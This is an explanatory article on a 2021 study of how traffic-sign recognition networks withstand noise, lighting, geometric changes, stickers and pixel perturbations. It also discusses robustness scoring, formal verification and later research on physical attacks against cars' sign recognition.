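# Robustness Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition: The 2021 Study by Arndt von Twickel and Colleagues

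## The study, its authors and the problem it addressed

*Robustness Testing of AI Systems* (2021) is a twelve-page conference paper on how to test whether an image-recognition neural network still gives the right answer when its input changes. Its authors are Christian Berghoff, Matthias Neu and Arndt von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), and Pavol Bielik and Petar Tsankov of LatticeFlow. They tested two networks that identify traffic signs in photographs, altering the photographs with noise, tilt, changed light, stickers and small pixel changes, and recorded how often an alteration led to a wrong answer. They presented the results in June 2021 at AIAI, a conference on applications of artificial intelligence, in Hersonissos, Crete.

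The paper builds on a longer technical report, *Reliability Assessment of Traffic Sign Classifiers*, which Bielik and Tsankov wrote for BSI in 2020 with Andreas Krause and Martin Vechev. Berghoff and colleagues refer readers to it for the complete list of tests and the exact limits of each. In *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a talk on BSI's plans for auditing AI, von Twickel (2023) describes the report as a study with LatticeFlow and the university ETH Zürich. None of the report's four authors worked at BSI, which suggests that the outside partners did much of the experimental work. LatticeFlow has a business interest in such tests. DEKRA, an inspection company, later announced a partnership with it to offer AI safety assessments, and Tsankov signed as LatticeFlow's chief executive.

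The 2021 paper lists its five authors alphabetically and does not state who did what, so von Twickel's contribution is unclear from it. He had come to the subject from robotics. The bibliography *Arndt von Twickel* lists his 2012 doctoral thesis on the neural control of walking in stick insects and its use in robots. According to *Dr. Arndt von Twickel*, a speaker biography from the intercharge network conference, he joined BSI in 2018 as a technical officer and project manager for biometrics, artificial intelligence and automotive security. He has headed the division for intelligent transport systems and Industry 4.0 (networked manufacturing) since early 2023, after the paper appeared.

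Von Twickel's part in an earlier article is better documented. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, surveyed how neural networks go wrong and how attackers make them go wrong. Connectionist systems consist of many simple connected units, unlike symbolic AI, in which people write the rules. All three conceived the article and reviewed the literature. Berghoff wrote the original draft with some help from Neu, and von Twickel made the figures and tables and edited the manuscript.

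Engineers design conventional software directly and can read it afterwards, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from data. The authors argued that this exposes neural networks to two kinds of attack that ordinary software does not face. An attacker can tamper with the training data or feed the finished network an input built to mislead it. Researchers had proposed many defences inside the network itself, but attackers who knew how a defence worked could get round it. The authors concluded that no single measure is enough and that developers have to combine several over the whole life of a system, such as documented and cryptographically signed training data, several networks running in parallel, and human supervision.

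They were also unsure whether anyone could ever formally certify that an arbitrary network works correctly, and they suggested the driving test as a model. Passing a driving test does not guarantee good driving, but the test enforces a certain standard, and an AI system might have to pass a comparable test before a regulator approves it. The traffic-sign study is an early attempt to work out what such a test could contain. The two groups were already in contact by March 2020, when Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel thanked Tsankov for discussions in their preprint. BSI also had its own reason to pursue the idea. It had set up a centre of excellence for AI in 2019 because, as its publication *Artificial Intelligence* explains, auditors cannot simply apply the standards for conventional IT to modern AI systems.

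### What a classifier learns and what its accuracy measures

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255 for red, for green and for blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the smaller of the two formats in the study, therefore consists of 3,072 numbers. An image classifier turns these numbers into a score for each possible class, here each type of traffic sign, and returns the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results on. The weights are the network's parameters.

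A training program sets these parameters automatically. They usually start as random values, so the network's first answers are useless. The program feeds the network a batch of labelled images, measures how far its scores are from the correct labels, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the network on unmodified images that they kept out of training. The share it labels correctly is called its standard accuracy.

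Anyone with access to the network can read its parameters, but they explain very little. Each parameter affects the scores of a great many images in combination with all the others, and no single one stands for a red border or the letter S. VGG-16, a common image network, has about 135 million parameters, according to Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel. A developer who knows exactly how she trained the network may still be unable to tell from its parameters what it will do with a given photograph, so in practice she has to run it to find out.

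She cannot run it on every possible image, though. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^24,576 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs of traffic signs. The training set of some forty thousand images is a sparse sample of that fraction and contains nothing from outside it. High standard accuracy is good evidence about further images from the same source as the training images, but weak evidence about anything that looks different. The 2020 article therefore treats the assurance from a test set as only heuristic.

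A network can score well for the wrong reason. In one illustration from the article, all the photographs of yield signs carry the tag "@yieldphoto", and the network has learned to rely on it. Its accuracy appears good until someone tests it on photographs without the tag.

### Glare and stickers

Unfamiliar inputs can arise accidentally or deliberately. For example, low sun can make part of a stop sign's red face look white. This is a natural perturbation, a change that can occur without an attacker. The harm it does depends on how often such light occurs and how well the training images covered it.

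In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) analysed a competition between sign classifiers. The winning entry, a committee of several networks, misread half of the images of one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. Overexposure had mostly wiped out the sign's yellow centre in those images, which accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. People generally have no trouble recognising the sign because its shape is unique.

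In an adversarial attack, someone might stick a few black and white strips on a stop sign, in positions computed to make a neural network misclassify it. If x is the original image and f(x) is the network's output, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong, often in a way chosen beforehand, while keeping δ small or at least inconspicuous.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a real stop sign so that a classifier would misread it. Their program searched for a single pattern that would work across many photographs from different distances and angles, and it confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti, which most people ignore. The classifier mistook the stop sign for a 45 speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

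The researchers showed that such a pattern still works on the street after it has been printed and is captured by an ordinary camera at changing distances. They had built the classifier themselves and had full access to its inner workings, and no car acted on its output. BSI's advice to consumers therefore overstates the experiment by calling it a test run on autonomous driving.

An attack differs from a natural perturbation in that the attacker searches for a change that causes an error. Almost any photograph has slightly altered versions that a network gets wrong. These rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can compute them efficiently. A network may therefore cope well with bad weather and still fail badly against an attacker. Looking at the sign is not always enough to tell the two cases apart. A sticker that a passer-by puts on a stop sign is a natural perturbation, but a similar sticker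 is an attack if its position was calculated to cause an error.

Most robustness research before 2021 dealt with attacks. Berghoff and colleagues focused on natural changes, for which they found far fewer results and no fine-grained, systematic assessment. The closest earlier work they name is CURE-TSR, a benchmark of traffic signs under difficult conditions by Temel and colleagues. Temel's networks reached at most 90% standard accuracy, so it was unclear how much more robust a network with 99% would be.

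### Why traffic signs are a hard case

Traffic signs are easy to recognise, judged by standard accuracy. Road authorities design them with a small set of shapes, colours and symbols so that drivers can recognise them quickly. In the 2011 competition that Stallkamp and colleagues analysed, the winning committee of neural networks labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human participant and 99.22% for the best one. A network later reached 99.71% on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum.

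Traffic sign recognition is difficult because no one controls the conditions under which a car takes its pictures. At a border-control gate, the operator chooses the camera, lighting and distance, and can ask a traveller to look up and try again, so the pictures in daily use closely resemble those used in training. On the road, light changes with the hour, season and weather. Signs tilt, fade, collect dirt and stickers, and get hidden by branches. The camera is also exposed to the weather, which dirties its lens and degrades its sensor, so that even a sign in perfect condition yields a poor image.

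Several of these things can happen at once, and it is not feasible to collect training images for every combination. A driver assistance system can hand control back to a person when conditions turn bad, but at the highest level of automation the system has to work in all environmental conditions, as BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* points out. BSI says that the 2020 case study on traffic signs was its first investigation of how far this can be tested.

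### The images and the two networks

The study used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of labelled sign images in 43 classes, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. Stallkamp and colleagues compiled the set by cutting images from about ten hours of video they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. It has no summer or night scenes, so a network can reach 99% accuracy on the test images without having processed any images of signs lit by headlights.

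They kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove past, and put all 30 in either the training data or the test data, so that no test sign also appears in training. This was a sound precaution, but the 12,630 test images show only 421 different signs. A single difficult sign can therefore cause up to 30 errors, or about 0.24 percentage points of standard accuracy, so small differences between networks call for some caution.

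The authors trained two networks on this material. The first, which they call pre-trained, starts from Inception-v3, a published network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general image collection. The authors then trained it further on the traffic signs. This step, known as fine-tuning, lets a network reuse what it has learned about edges, shapes and textures. The resulting network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and reaches a standard accuracy of 99.0%, misclassifying about 126 test images.

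The self-trained network uses a smaller version of the same architecture and was trained only on GTSRB. Its input images are 32 by 32 pixels, and it reaches 97.4% accuracy, or roughly 330 errors. No image in GTSRB is more than 266 pixels high or 232 wide, so the pre-trained network always receives enlarged images, while the self-trained one loses detail from the larger ones. The two networks differ in size, prior training and resolution, so if one is more robust, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible.

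During training, the authors altered the images at random, a common technique called data augmentation. The program cropped each image to sides between 0.6 and 1.0 of their original length, rotated it by up to 15 degrees in either direction, and changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue by a factor of up to 0.1. It also turned the image grey with a probability of 0.1, then scaled it to the network's input size. The label stayed the same, so training encouraged each network to give the same answer with or without the changes.

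The augmentation matters for interpreting the results because it trained the networks on changes in rotation and brightness, which are among the changes for which the authors later computed a robustness score. This score is the share of correctly classified images for which they found no permitted change that caused an error. The augmentation did not include image noise, stickers, or light that falls unevenly across a sign.

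## How the study defines and measures robustness

Suppose a network f gives a test image x its correct label y. A robustness property is a set T of permitted changes to the image, such as all rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction. The image counts as robust if f(t(x)) = y for every change t in T, so a single rotation that leads to a wrong label makes it non-robust.

The definition only makes sense if the correct label stays the same, so a person looking at the altered picture should still see the same sign. If a program darkens a sign until it is black, the image no longer has a correct label. Mirroring can change the label, turning a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign, so Berghoff and colleagues flipped only images whose class would stay the same.

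### Four families of change

Image noise represents imperfect conditions when the camera takes the picture or software prepares it. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount, usually small and occasionally large, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Uniform noise also shifts each value randomly, but every amount within a fixed range is equally likely. Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as a faulty sensor might.

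Pixel perturbations let each pixel change independently of the others within an overall limit. An L0 bound limits how many pixels change, but those pixels can take any colour. An L∞ bound limits how far each value can move, and every value in the image can move at the same time. With an L∞ bound of 2, for example, a red value of 100 can become anything from 98 to 102. The paper names no physical cause for this family. Specks on a lens look a little like an L0 change, but their positions aren't chosen to confuse a network. These bounds come from research on adversarial attacks, and they describe deliberate attacks better than the effects of weather.

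Geometric transformations mostly represent changes in the sign's position relative to the camera. Rotation represents a bent post, translation a sign that is off-centre in the image, scaling a change of distance, and shearing a slanted view. The authors also include blurring and sharpening in this group, which correspond to faults in taking or processing the image.

The colour transformations are brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, conversion to grey and a reduced number of colour levels. They represent changes in lighting or in the camera's colour processing.

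The exact bounds of each set are in the technical report of 2020, and the paper does not describe how the program searched within them. Widening a set can lower the true score but cannot raise it. An image that survives every rotation up to 15 degrees also survives every rotation up to 5 degrees, but the reverse may not be true. If a network scores 95% for one property and 60% for another, the second kind of change may be more harmful, or its bounds may be wider.

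### The robustness score

The robustness score for a property T is a simple fraction:

score(T) = correctly classified images with no failure found under T / all correctly classified images

Berghoff and colleagues illustrate the robustness score with a hypothetical network that scores 86.5% for rotations up to 15 degrees. The score excludes images that the network misclassifies even when unaltered, since they would trivially fail any robustness property. If the network had the same 99.0% standard accuracy as their pre-trained network on the 12,630 GTSRB test images, about 12,500 images would count. For 13.5% of these, or about 1,690, the program would have found at least one rotation that produces a wrong label.

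Dropping the images a network misclassifies separates robustness from accuracy, but it also gives each network its own set of images. The self-trained network, at 97.4% accuracy, would be scored on about 12,300. The dropped images are probably among the hardest, so the less accurate network is tested on slightly easier images. Multiplying the score by standard accuracy removes this advantage. In the example, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly is 0.990 × 0.865, or 85.6%. The correction is small here, but it would be large for a network with 80% accuracy.

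The score uses the worst case for each image, so it is much stricter than average accuracy on randomly altered images. Suppose the program tries the 31 whole-degree angles from −15 to +15, and each of the 1,690 images fails at only one of them. The robustness score is still 86.5%, but rotating each of the 12,500 images by one of those angles at random would give an average accuracy of about 99.6%.

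Researchers call both numbers robustness. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a testing tool that applies one setting at a time, such as a given strength of blur, to all test images and records the share that the network labels correctly. It then averages these shares over the settings. The same network would score about 98.6% on that measure if it kept misreading the images it misread at the start. This kind of average is useful for estimating how often a car will misread signs, if the settings resemble road conditions. The worst case is better for finding weaknesses, since an average can hide an error that occurs at only one angle.

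### What a search can establish

An image is robust only if no change in T produces a wrong label, but a program can usually test only some of those changes. A single wrong label proves that the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm the error by running the network on the altered image. If the program finds no errors, the image may still fail under a change that was not tested. For example, a program that tries only whole degrees will miss an error that occurs only at 7.4 degrees. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true score for the images tested, and a better search can lower it without any change to the network.

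How far the measured score lies above the true one depends on the property. Rotation has only one quantity to vary, so a program can test it in very fine steps and come close to the truth. Pixel changes are another matter:

- If a single pixel of a 32 by 32 image may take any colour, there are about 17 billion altered versions of each photograph.
- If every colour value may move by at most one step, there are 3^3,072 versions, a number with 1,466 digits.

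Nobody can test every possible change to an image, so a program has to search selectively for failures. It can calculate how each pixel value affects the network's scores, using much the same mathematics as training, and change the image to favour a wrong class. This often works well, but if the program finds no failure, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. Berghoff and colleagues point out that the field had no agreed framework for measuring robustness to attacks.

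Combining changes also quickly increases the number of tests. Arif and colleagues count 216 settings for three kinds of change at six levels each, which requires 2.7 million runs of the network on 12,500 images. Their tool runs only the settings with one or two changes and trains a second model to predict the results for the others, with an average error below 7%. This is a sensible way to save computation when estimating averages, but it could not establish that the network recognizes a particular image correctly at every setting.

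### How much confidence more testing can buy

Berghoff and colleagues concede that testing gives no absolute guarantee, but they add that the amount of testing "can be adjusted to achieve the required confidence level" about whether the model is correct. The second claim is true in one situation and false in another.

A statistical limit on the failure rate holds for conditions that a tester draws at random from a known distribution. If the network's true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability that it would get 3,000 independent draws right would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 draws can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. After n draws without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million draws.

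GTSRB does not quite meet these conditions. Images of the same sign tend to fail together, and the test set has only 421 signs. If each sign counts as one draw, even a test with no failures only puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.7%. The distribution is also unknown, because the data set does not record how often German road signs tilt by, say, 12 degrees. A tester who draws angles evenly between −15 and +15 degrees measures the failure rate for an assumed distribution.

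The calculation does not help against an attacker. If one in a million permitted changes causes an error, a tester who makes 3,000 random draws has a 99.7% chance of missing all such changes, and will then correctly report a very low failure rate. But an attacker needs only one such change and can compute it. Stronger attacks test for this danger better than additional random draws do, but no number of failed attacks gives the probability that the next one will fail.

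### Proof instead of search

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no change within stated bounds alters the network's answer. A verification tool takes a range for every pixel value and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network can reach, rather than running the network on altered images one at a time. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can cause an error.

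The ranges tend to be too wide. If two units both carry the value a and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but a tool that treats the units as independent gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess builds up over many layers until the ranges for different classes overlap and the result is inconclusive. Better tools track how the values depend on each other. If that is not enough, they split the problem into smaller cases and try to prove each one, which can take a very long time for a large network.

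For any set of images, the share proven robust is a lower bound on true robustness, and the share with no failure found is an upper bound. Images with neither a proof nor a known failure remain undecided.

In 2021, Berghoff and colleagues had three objections to relying on proofs of robustness. First, the methods did not scale to the large networks used in practice. Second, they handled few kinds of property, mostly L0- or L∞-style pixel changes, and even a simple rotation was hard to encode. Third, a proof about pixel changes could create a false sense of security about everything else. Tsankov, one of the colleagues, had himself co-written AI2, one of the verification methods that the paper cites.

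Scale is still a problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) described neural network verification as an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) did so again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each tool in this annual contest has a limited time to prove that a network satisfies a given property or to find a counterexample. Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain 10 for a right one.

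One set of problems in the 2026 contest uses GTSRB. It combines three networks, three test images for each network and five L∞ bounds from 1 to 15, making 45 problems with a limit of eight minutes each. The networks are simplified, with most or all of their parameters restricted to −1 and +1. The best of them labels 96.45% of the German signs correctly, a lower share than either network in the 2021 study. At eight minutes an image, computing a full robustness score over 12,500 images could take 69 days for a single property.

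Other problems in the contest involve much larger networks. VGG-16 has 18 problems, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Teams attempt these problems, but their tools do not necessarily succeed. Full-sized vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are so hard to verify that the organisers of that benchmark cut the models down to two or three layers. The two resulting networks label only about 60% of small test photographs correctly, and the property to be verified allows each pixel value to change by only one step out of 255.

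The objection about narrow properties has weakened somewhat. In another benchmark from 2026, a second network generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including the distance. A tool can then examine a range of distances, which is much closer to a road condition than independent pixel changes are. But the result is only as realistic as the generated images, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels.

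Tests can also give a false sense of security, because they cover only the properties the tester has listed. However, a test can use any change that a program can make to an image, whereas a proof needs a mathematical description that the verification tool can handle. Both methods miss some dangers. BSI warns, for example, that an attacker can project a traffic sign onto a wall. A classifier that reads the projected sign correctly satisfies every robustness property, but the car may still obey a sign that is not there.

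Even after a successful proof, a result very close to the boundary between two classes can depend on the software that runs the network, because many verification tools assume exact arithmetic whereas computers round. The organisers of the 2026 contest tightened their rules for this reason. They had previously accepted counterexamples that broke the stated bounds by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations without attempting proofs. When the search suggests that there are none, it reports the property as satisfied, an answer its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". A good robustness score can likewise give confidence, but it does not prove that a network is robust.

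A network's reading of a sign can also be provably stable but wrong. If a network misreads a sign, a tool may be able to prove that it will misread every slightly altered version too. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024) calls the relationship between certified robustness and correctness unclear. This does little harm in a test, where the correct labels are known, but a car on the road has no label to compare with. As a possible first step towards guarantees, Berghoff and colleagues suggest that a network could decline to answer for inputs where no proof is available.

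### From failures to new data and new tests

Developers can see from a low score that something is wrong, but not what to fix. They therefore sort the failed images by sign and by property, compare them with the images that passed, and look for a condition that the failures share. For the self-trained network and the priority road sign, Berghoff and colleagues identified direct sunlight, very low brightness, objects covering part of the sign, and backgrounds that resemble it. The winning committee of 2011 also misclassified this sign, a yellow diamond, when it was overexposed, so at least one of these failure modes was not unique to the self-trained network.

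Von Twickel and colleagues also recommend plotting robustness across the whole range of a change, such as rotation, instead of reporting one number. A rotation plot could show that nearly all errors occur beyond 12 degrees, or only when the sign tilts to the left. Two networks with the same score might have quite different plots.

Once the developers know a failure mode, they can collect, alter or synthesise training images that show it and retrain the network. They can also write a new property. For example, a test that brightens the whole image evenly does not represent a sign half in sunlight, so the authors added one that lightens some parts of the image and darkens others. The next round of tests uses the retrained network and the longer list of properties.

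The 2021 paper proposes this loop but reports no retrained network, and it describes better training data only as a promising direction. It also does not discuss a risk in the loop. If developers choose new training images by studying failures on the test set, the test images gradually lose their independence, and the score can rise because the network has adapted to those 421 signs. To find out whether the network has become more robust, developers would need photographs of signs that played no part in the earlier rounds.

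## What the tests found and how far the findings reach

Both networks performed well with simple changes to the whole image, such as rotation or a shift in hue, but poorly with uneven light and stickers. The table lists the robustness scores that Berghoff and colleagues measured.

| Permitted change | Self-trained network | Pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Rotation | 97.6% | 99.5% |
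| Gaussian noise | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Brightness, same change everywhere | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Scaling | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Pixel changes with an L0 bound | 61.3% | 96.8% |
| Pixel changes with an L∞ bound | 53.5% | 2.1% |
| Brightness, varying across the image | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| One sticker on the sign | 33.8% | 27.2% |

Both networks score at least 93.9% on hue, rotation, Gaussian noise and uniform brightness. Small gaps in this range mean little. For example, the pre-trained network leads by 0.3 percentage points on hue, or fewer than 40 images, so one or two difficult signs could account for the whole difference.

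Von Twickel and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to their augmentation of the training images, which didn't include stickers or uneven light. This can't be the whole explanation, because the augmentation didn't include noise either, and both networks handle Gaussian noise well.

### The reversal under pixel changes

The pre-trained network has the higher standard accuracy and leads on the first six tests in the table. Under L0 changes, which can give a limited number of pixels any colour, only 3.2% of its images fail, compared with more than a third for the self-trained network. But under L∞ changes, which can shift every pixel value slightly, about half of the self-trained network's images pass, compared with only 2.1% of the pre-trained network's, or roughly 260 out of 12,500.

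The network scores 98.8% on images with Gaussian noise but only 2.1% when a search chooses the changes within an L∞ bound. Random noise favours a wrong class at some pixels and the correct class at others, so the effects largely cancel. The search can choose the direction of change for each pixel so that the effects add up.

Image resolution may explain much of the reversal. The pre-trained network receives 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values per image, about 87 times as many as the self-trained network's 3,072. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of n values, each with a weight of size w. If every value can change by up to ε, the score can change by up to nwε. Larger networks tend to have smaller weights per input, but even if w shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the largest possible change still grows in proportion to √n. With 87 times as many values, it is about nine times as large. This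 is only a rough guide, because real networks are more complicated and neighbouring pixels in an enlarged photograph are nearly identical.

Under an L0 bound, higher resolution is an advantage. Ten pixels are about 1% of a 32 by 32 image but only 0.01% of a 299 by 299 image. Resolution alone could therefore push both results in the observed direction. Von Twickel and colleagues write that they accounted for resolution in testing to avoid distorting the results, but the paper does not describe the adjustment, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap is due to something else.

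The reversal shows that high accuracy and good scores on several properties do not guarantee a good score on another. The two networks also differ in size, so the comparison cannot establish whether accuracy or prior training makes a network fragile. To separate the causes, a tester could train one architecture at both resolutions, with and without prior training, and compare the four results. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) similarly separated the choice of architecture from the choice of data set in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*. They found that the older networks that most sign research relies on are significantly easier to attack than general-purpose ones.

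### Uneven light and stickers

Most of the basic tests would suit any photograph, but Berghoff and colleagues added two that reflect conditions on the road. The first, which they call adaptive brightness, uses uneven light to imitate how different surfaces reflect and absorb it. The self-trained network drops from 93.9% on uniform brightness to 37.4% on this test, and the pre-trained network from 96.6% to 56.1%.

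Some drop was to be expected, because adaptive brightness has many quantities to vary where uniform brightness has only one, which gives the search far more ways to cause an error. Some of the resulting patterns of light and dark may never occur on a road, so the 37.4% does not estimate how many signs the network would read correctly in patchy shade. But the drop is large enough that a good score on uniform brightness is poor evidence of how the network performs in uneven light.

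Real differences in light can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that sorted real photographs from the ten largest GTSRB classes into a dark group and a bright group. Ordinary classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy when the brightness changed. Using a second model during training to turn dark images into realistic bright ones improved this by between 10 and 20%. The split is harsher than normal training, in which a network receives both dark and bright images, but the experiment did not search for a worst case.

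The other road-specific test places one sticker on the sign and varies its position, size and orientation. The self-trained network classified 33.8% of its images correctly with every placement tried, and the pre-trained network 27.2%. For the remaining images, the program found at least one placement that caused an error. A randomly placed sticker would cause fewer errors, but the paper does not report how many placements failed for each image.

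The result also depends heavily on the maximum sticker size. If a sticker covers the first digit of a speed limit, a person can't read the sign either, so the error is weak evidence of a flaw in the network. But the authors note that stickers on signs are common in cities, and they call it "audacious" to use such brittle models where safety or security is at stake.

The scores count every error equally, although some are much more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes a classifier that often misread a 20 speed limit sign as 70, which could make a car speed up dangerously. Confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing matters less, because both signs mean the driver should take care. Two networks with the same sticker score could therefore pose different risks.

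### Two changes at once

On the road, a sign may be both off-centre in the picture and unusually close. Berghoff and colleagues tested pairs of changes and found that the score for a pair was usually lower than for either change alone. In their main example, the score was 94.7% for translation, 93.0% for scaling and 85.5% for both together.

A lower score is not surprising if the combined test also allows each change on its own, because every image that fails one of the separate tests then fails the combined test as well. But the combination also causes additional failures. Translation alone causes 5.3% of the images to fail and scaling alone 7.0%, so at most 5.3 + 7.0 = 12.3% of the images fail a separate test. The combined test finds failures in 14.5%, so at least 14.5 − 12.3 = 2.2% of the images pass both separate tests and fail only when the program applies both changes.

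The true share is probably higher, because a difficult image is likely to fail more than one test. If every image that fails under translation also fails under scaling, only 7.0% of the images fail under either change alone, and 7.5% fail only when the two are combined. A plausible reason is that a sign still fits in the picture when it is only enlarged or only shifted, but gets cut off at the edge when it is both.

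The calculation assumes that all three scores come from the same network, images and bounds, which the comparison implies but the paper does not state. The 93.0% for scaling matches neither network's score in the basic test (89.0% and 96.9%), so the researchers apparently used different bounds or images for the combinations. This difference does not affect the calculation as long as the three scores share the same conditions.

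Their other example is weaker. The score is 96.1% with rotation, 96.9% with blur and 93.5% with both. The failures from rotation alone and blur alone could add up to 3.9 + 3.1 = 7.0%, which is more than the 6.5% that fail in the combined test. Combinations may cause additional failures here too, but these numbers do not prove it.

More recent work supports the concern about combinations. Arif and colleagues tested a GTSRB network with 97.6% accuracy on images altered by darkening, video transmission errors, blur and overexposure, in combinations of up to four. As they added changes, accuracy fell and varied more between combinations. Their scores are averages, so the decline does not depend on a search for the worst case. However, combining many changes can also make an image unreadable to people. They tried to exclude such images with an automatic measure of image quality, but across their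 tests, readable and unreadable images sometimes got the same value.

### Why failures cluster in sunlight

The self-trained network's failure modes on the priority road sign, such as direct sunlight, come from images that it classified correctly until the program altered them. Sunlight alone did not cause these errors, but it seems to have left the network with little margin.

In direct sun, the sign's yellow centre can look almost as white as its border. In a very dark photograph, all pixel values are close to zero, so yellow and white differ only slightly. In either case, a small further change can remove the remaining difference. An object in front of the sign or a background of similar colour instead affects the outline, the sign's other distinguishing feature.

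The paper illustrates these conditions for one sign and one network and gives no failure rates by condition. A cluster of failures in sunlight may also come from repeated images of a few signs that share some other trait, such as a worn surface. A tester could check this by adding artificial glare to images that had passed and measuring how many then fail.

### Small networks and cropped photographs

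Von Twickel and colleagues trained both networks with very limited resources, and they expect car makers' networks to be more robust on average. They argue that manufacturers need a systematic test regardless. That is fair, but the expected improvement also needs testing, because the network with far more prior training did worse in their study on L∞ changes and on stickers.

Models trained on a much larger data set also do less well on unfamiliar signs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) compiled over a million sign images in 454 classes and compared 19 models. They tested how well the models transfer to a new region by leaving out all training images from that region. On German signs from GTSRB, accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 95.0%, below the 97.4% and 99.0% of the two networks that Berghoff and colleagues had trained on GTSRB itself. CLIP,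 a model that matches images with text, was best on nine of the ten data sets, but SimCLR was on GTSRB. Berghoff and colleagues' results come from two networks and one data set, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions about sign recognition.

All the test images are cropped around a sign, but a car has to find the sign first. The 2021 paper does not discuss this further limit. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested sign recognition on embedded vehicle hardware and found that locating the sign was the weak point on dark rural roads. Once the system had found a sign, it classified the cropped image reliably, however dark the scene, so a robustness score for cropped images would not have reflected the main problem.

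*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar pattern from about 35 minutes of driving through construction zones. The system recognised only 21 of 39 speed limit signs (53.85%) and missed many in night rain and heavy fog, but it never reported a wrong speed for a sign. It caught at least one sign in nine of the ten video clips, so a driver would often have received the right limit despite the misses. A score that treats each photograph separately shows neither kind of result.

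### From the network to the car

Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that they did little testing against deliberate attacks. They expect specialised attacks to lower the scores further and consider vulnerability to them much harder to fix than natural failures. They add that some attacks require far more effort than others, so not every attack is realistic.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well published attacks work on cars sold to the public. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the security conference NDSS in 2025. The researchers drove four recent car models past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with stickers meant to hide the signs from the cars. They had no access to the cars' software and designed the stickers using two public neural networks. They tested three attack methods with each network on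 five combinations of car and sign type, and ran each of the 30 tests three times.

In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the stop sign function of the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring the attacks between research networks. An attack that works on one network may thus fail on most cars, but a popular brand can still be fully vulnerable to a particular attack.

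Wang and colleagues think that memory partly explains the low rate. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for only one second, and still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker hides the sign each time with a probability of 90%, the probability that the car never detects it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Successive video frames resemble each other, so the chances are not independent in practice, but repeated chances still make a sign harder to hide. When the researchers took memory into account, the success rate of some earlier hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to at most 6.6%.

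Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The test conditions may also have helped the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, since it counts all sales of five brands on the basis of four car models.

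Memory helps an attacker who uses fake signs, because a single false detection may be enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested images that look like ordinary logos or graffiti to people but that a car detects as a traffic sign. The attack had a 97% success rate against the commercial systems of two leading car brands. The low rate in the NDSS study therefore does not show that commercial systems are safe in general. The 2021 tests do not cover fake signs, since every image they use shows a real sign.

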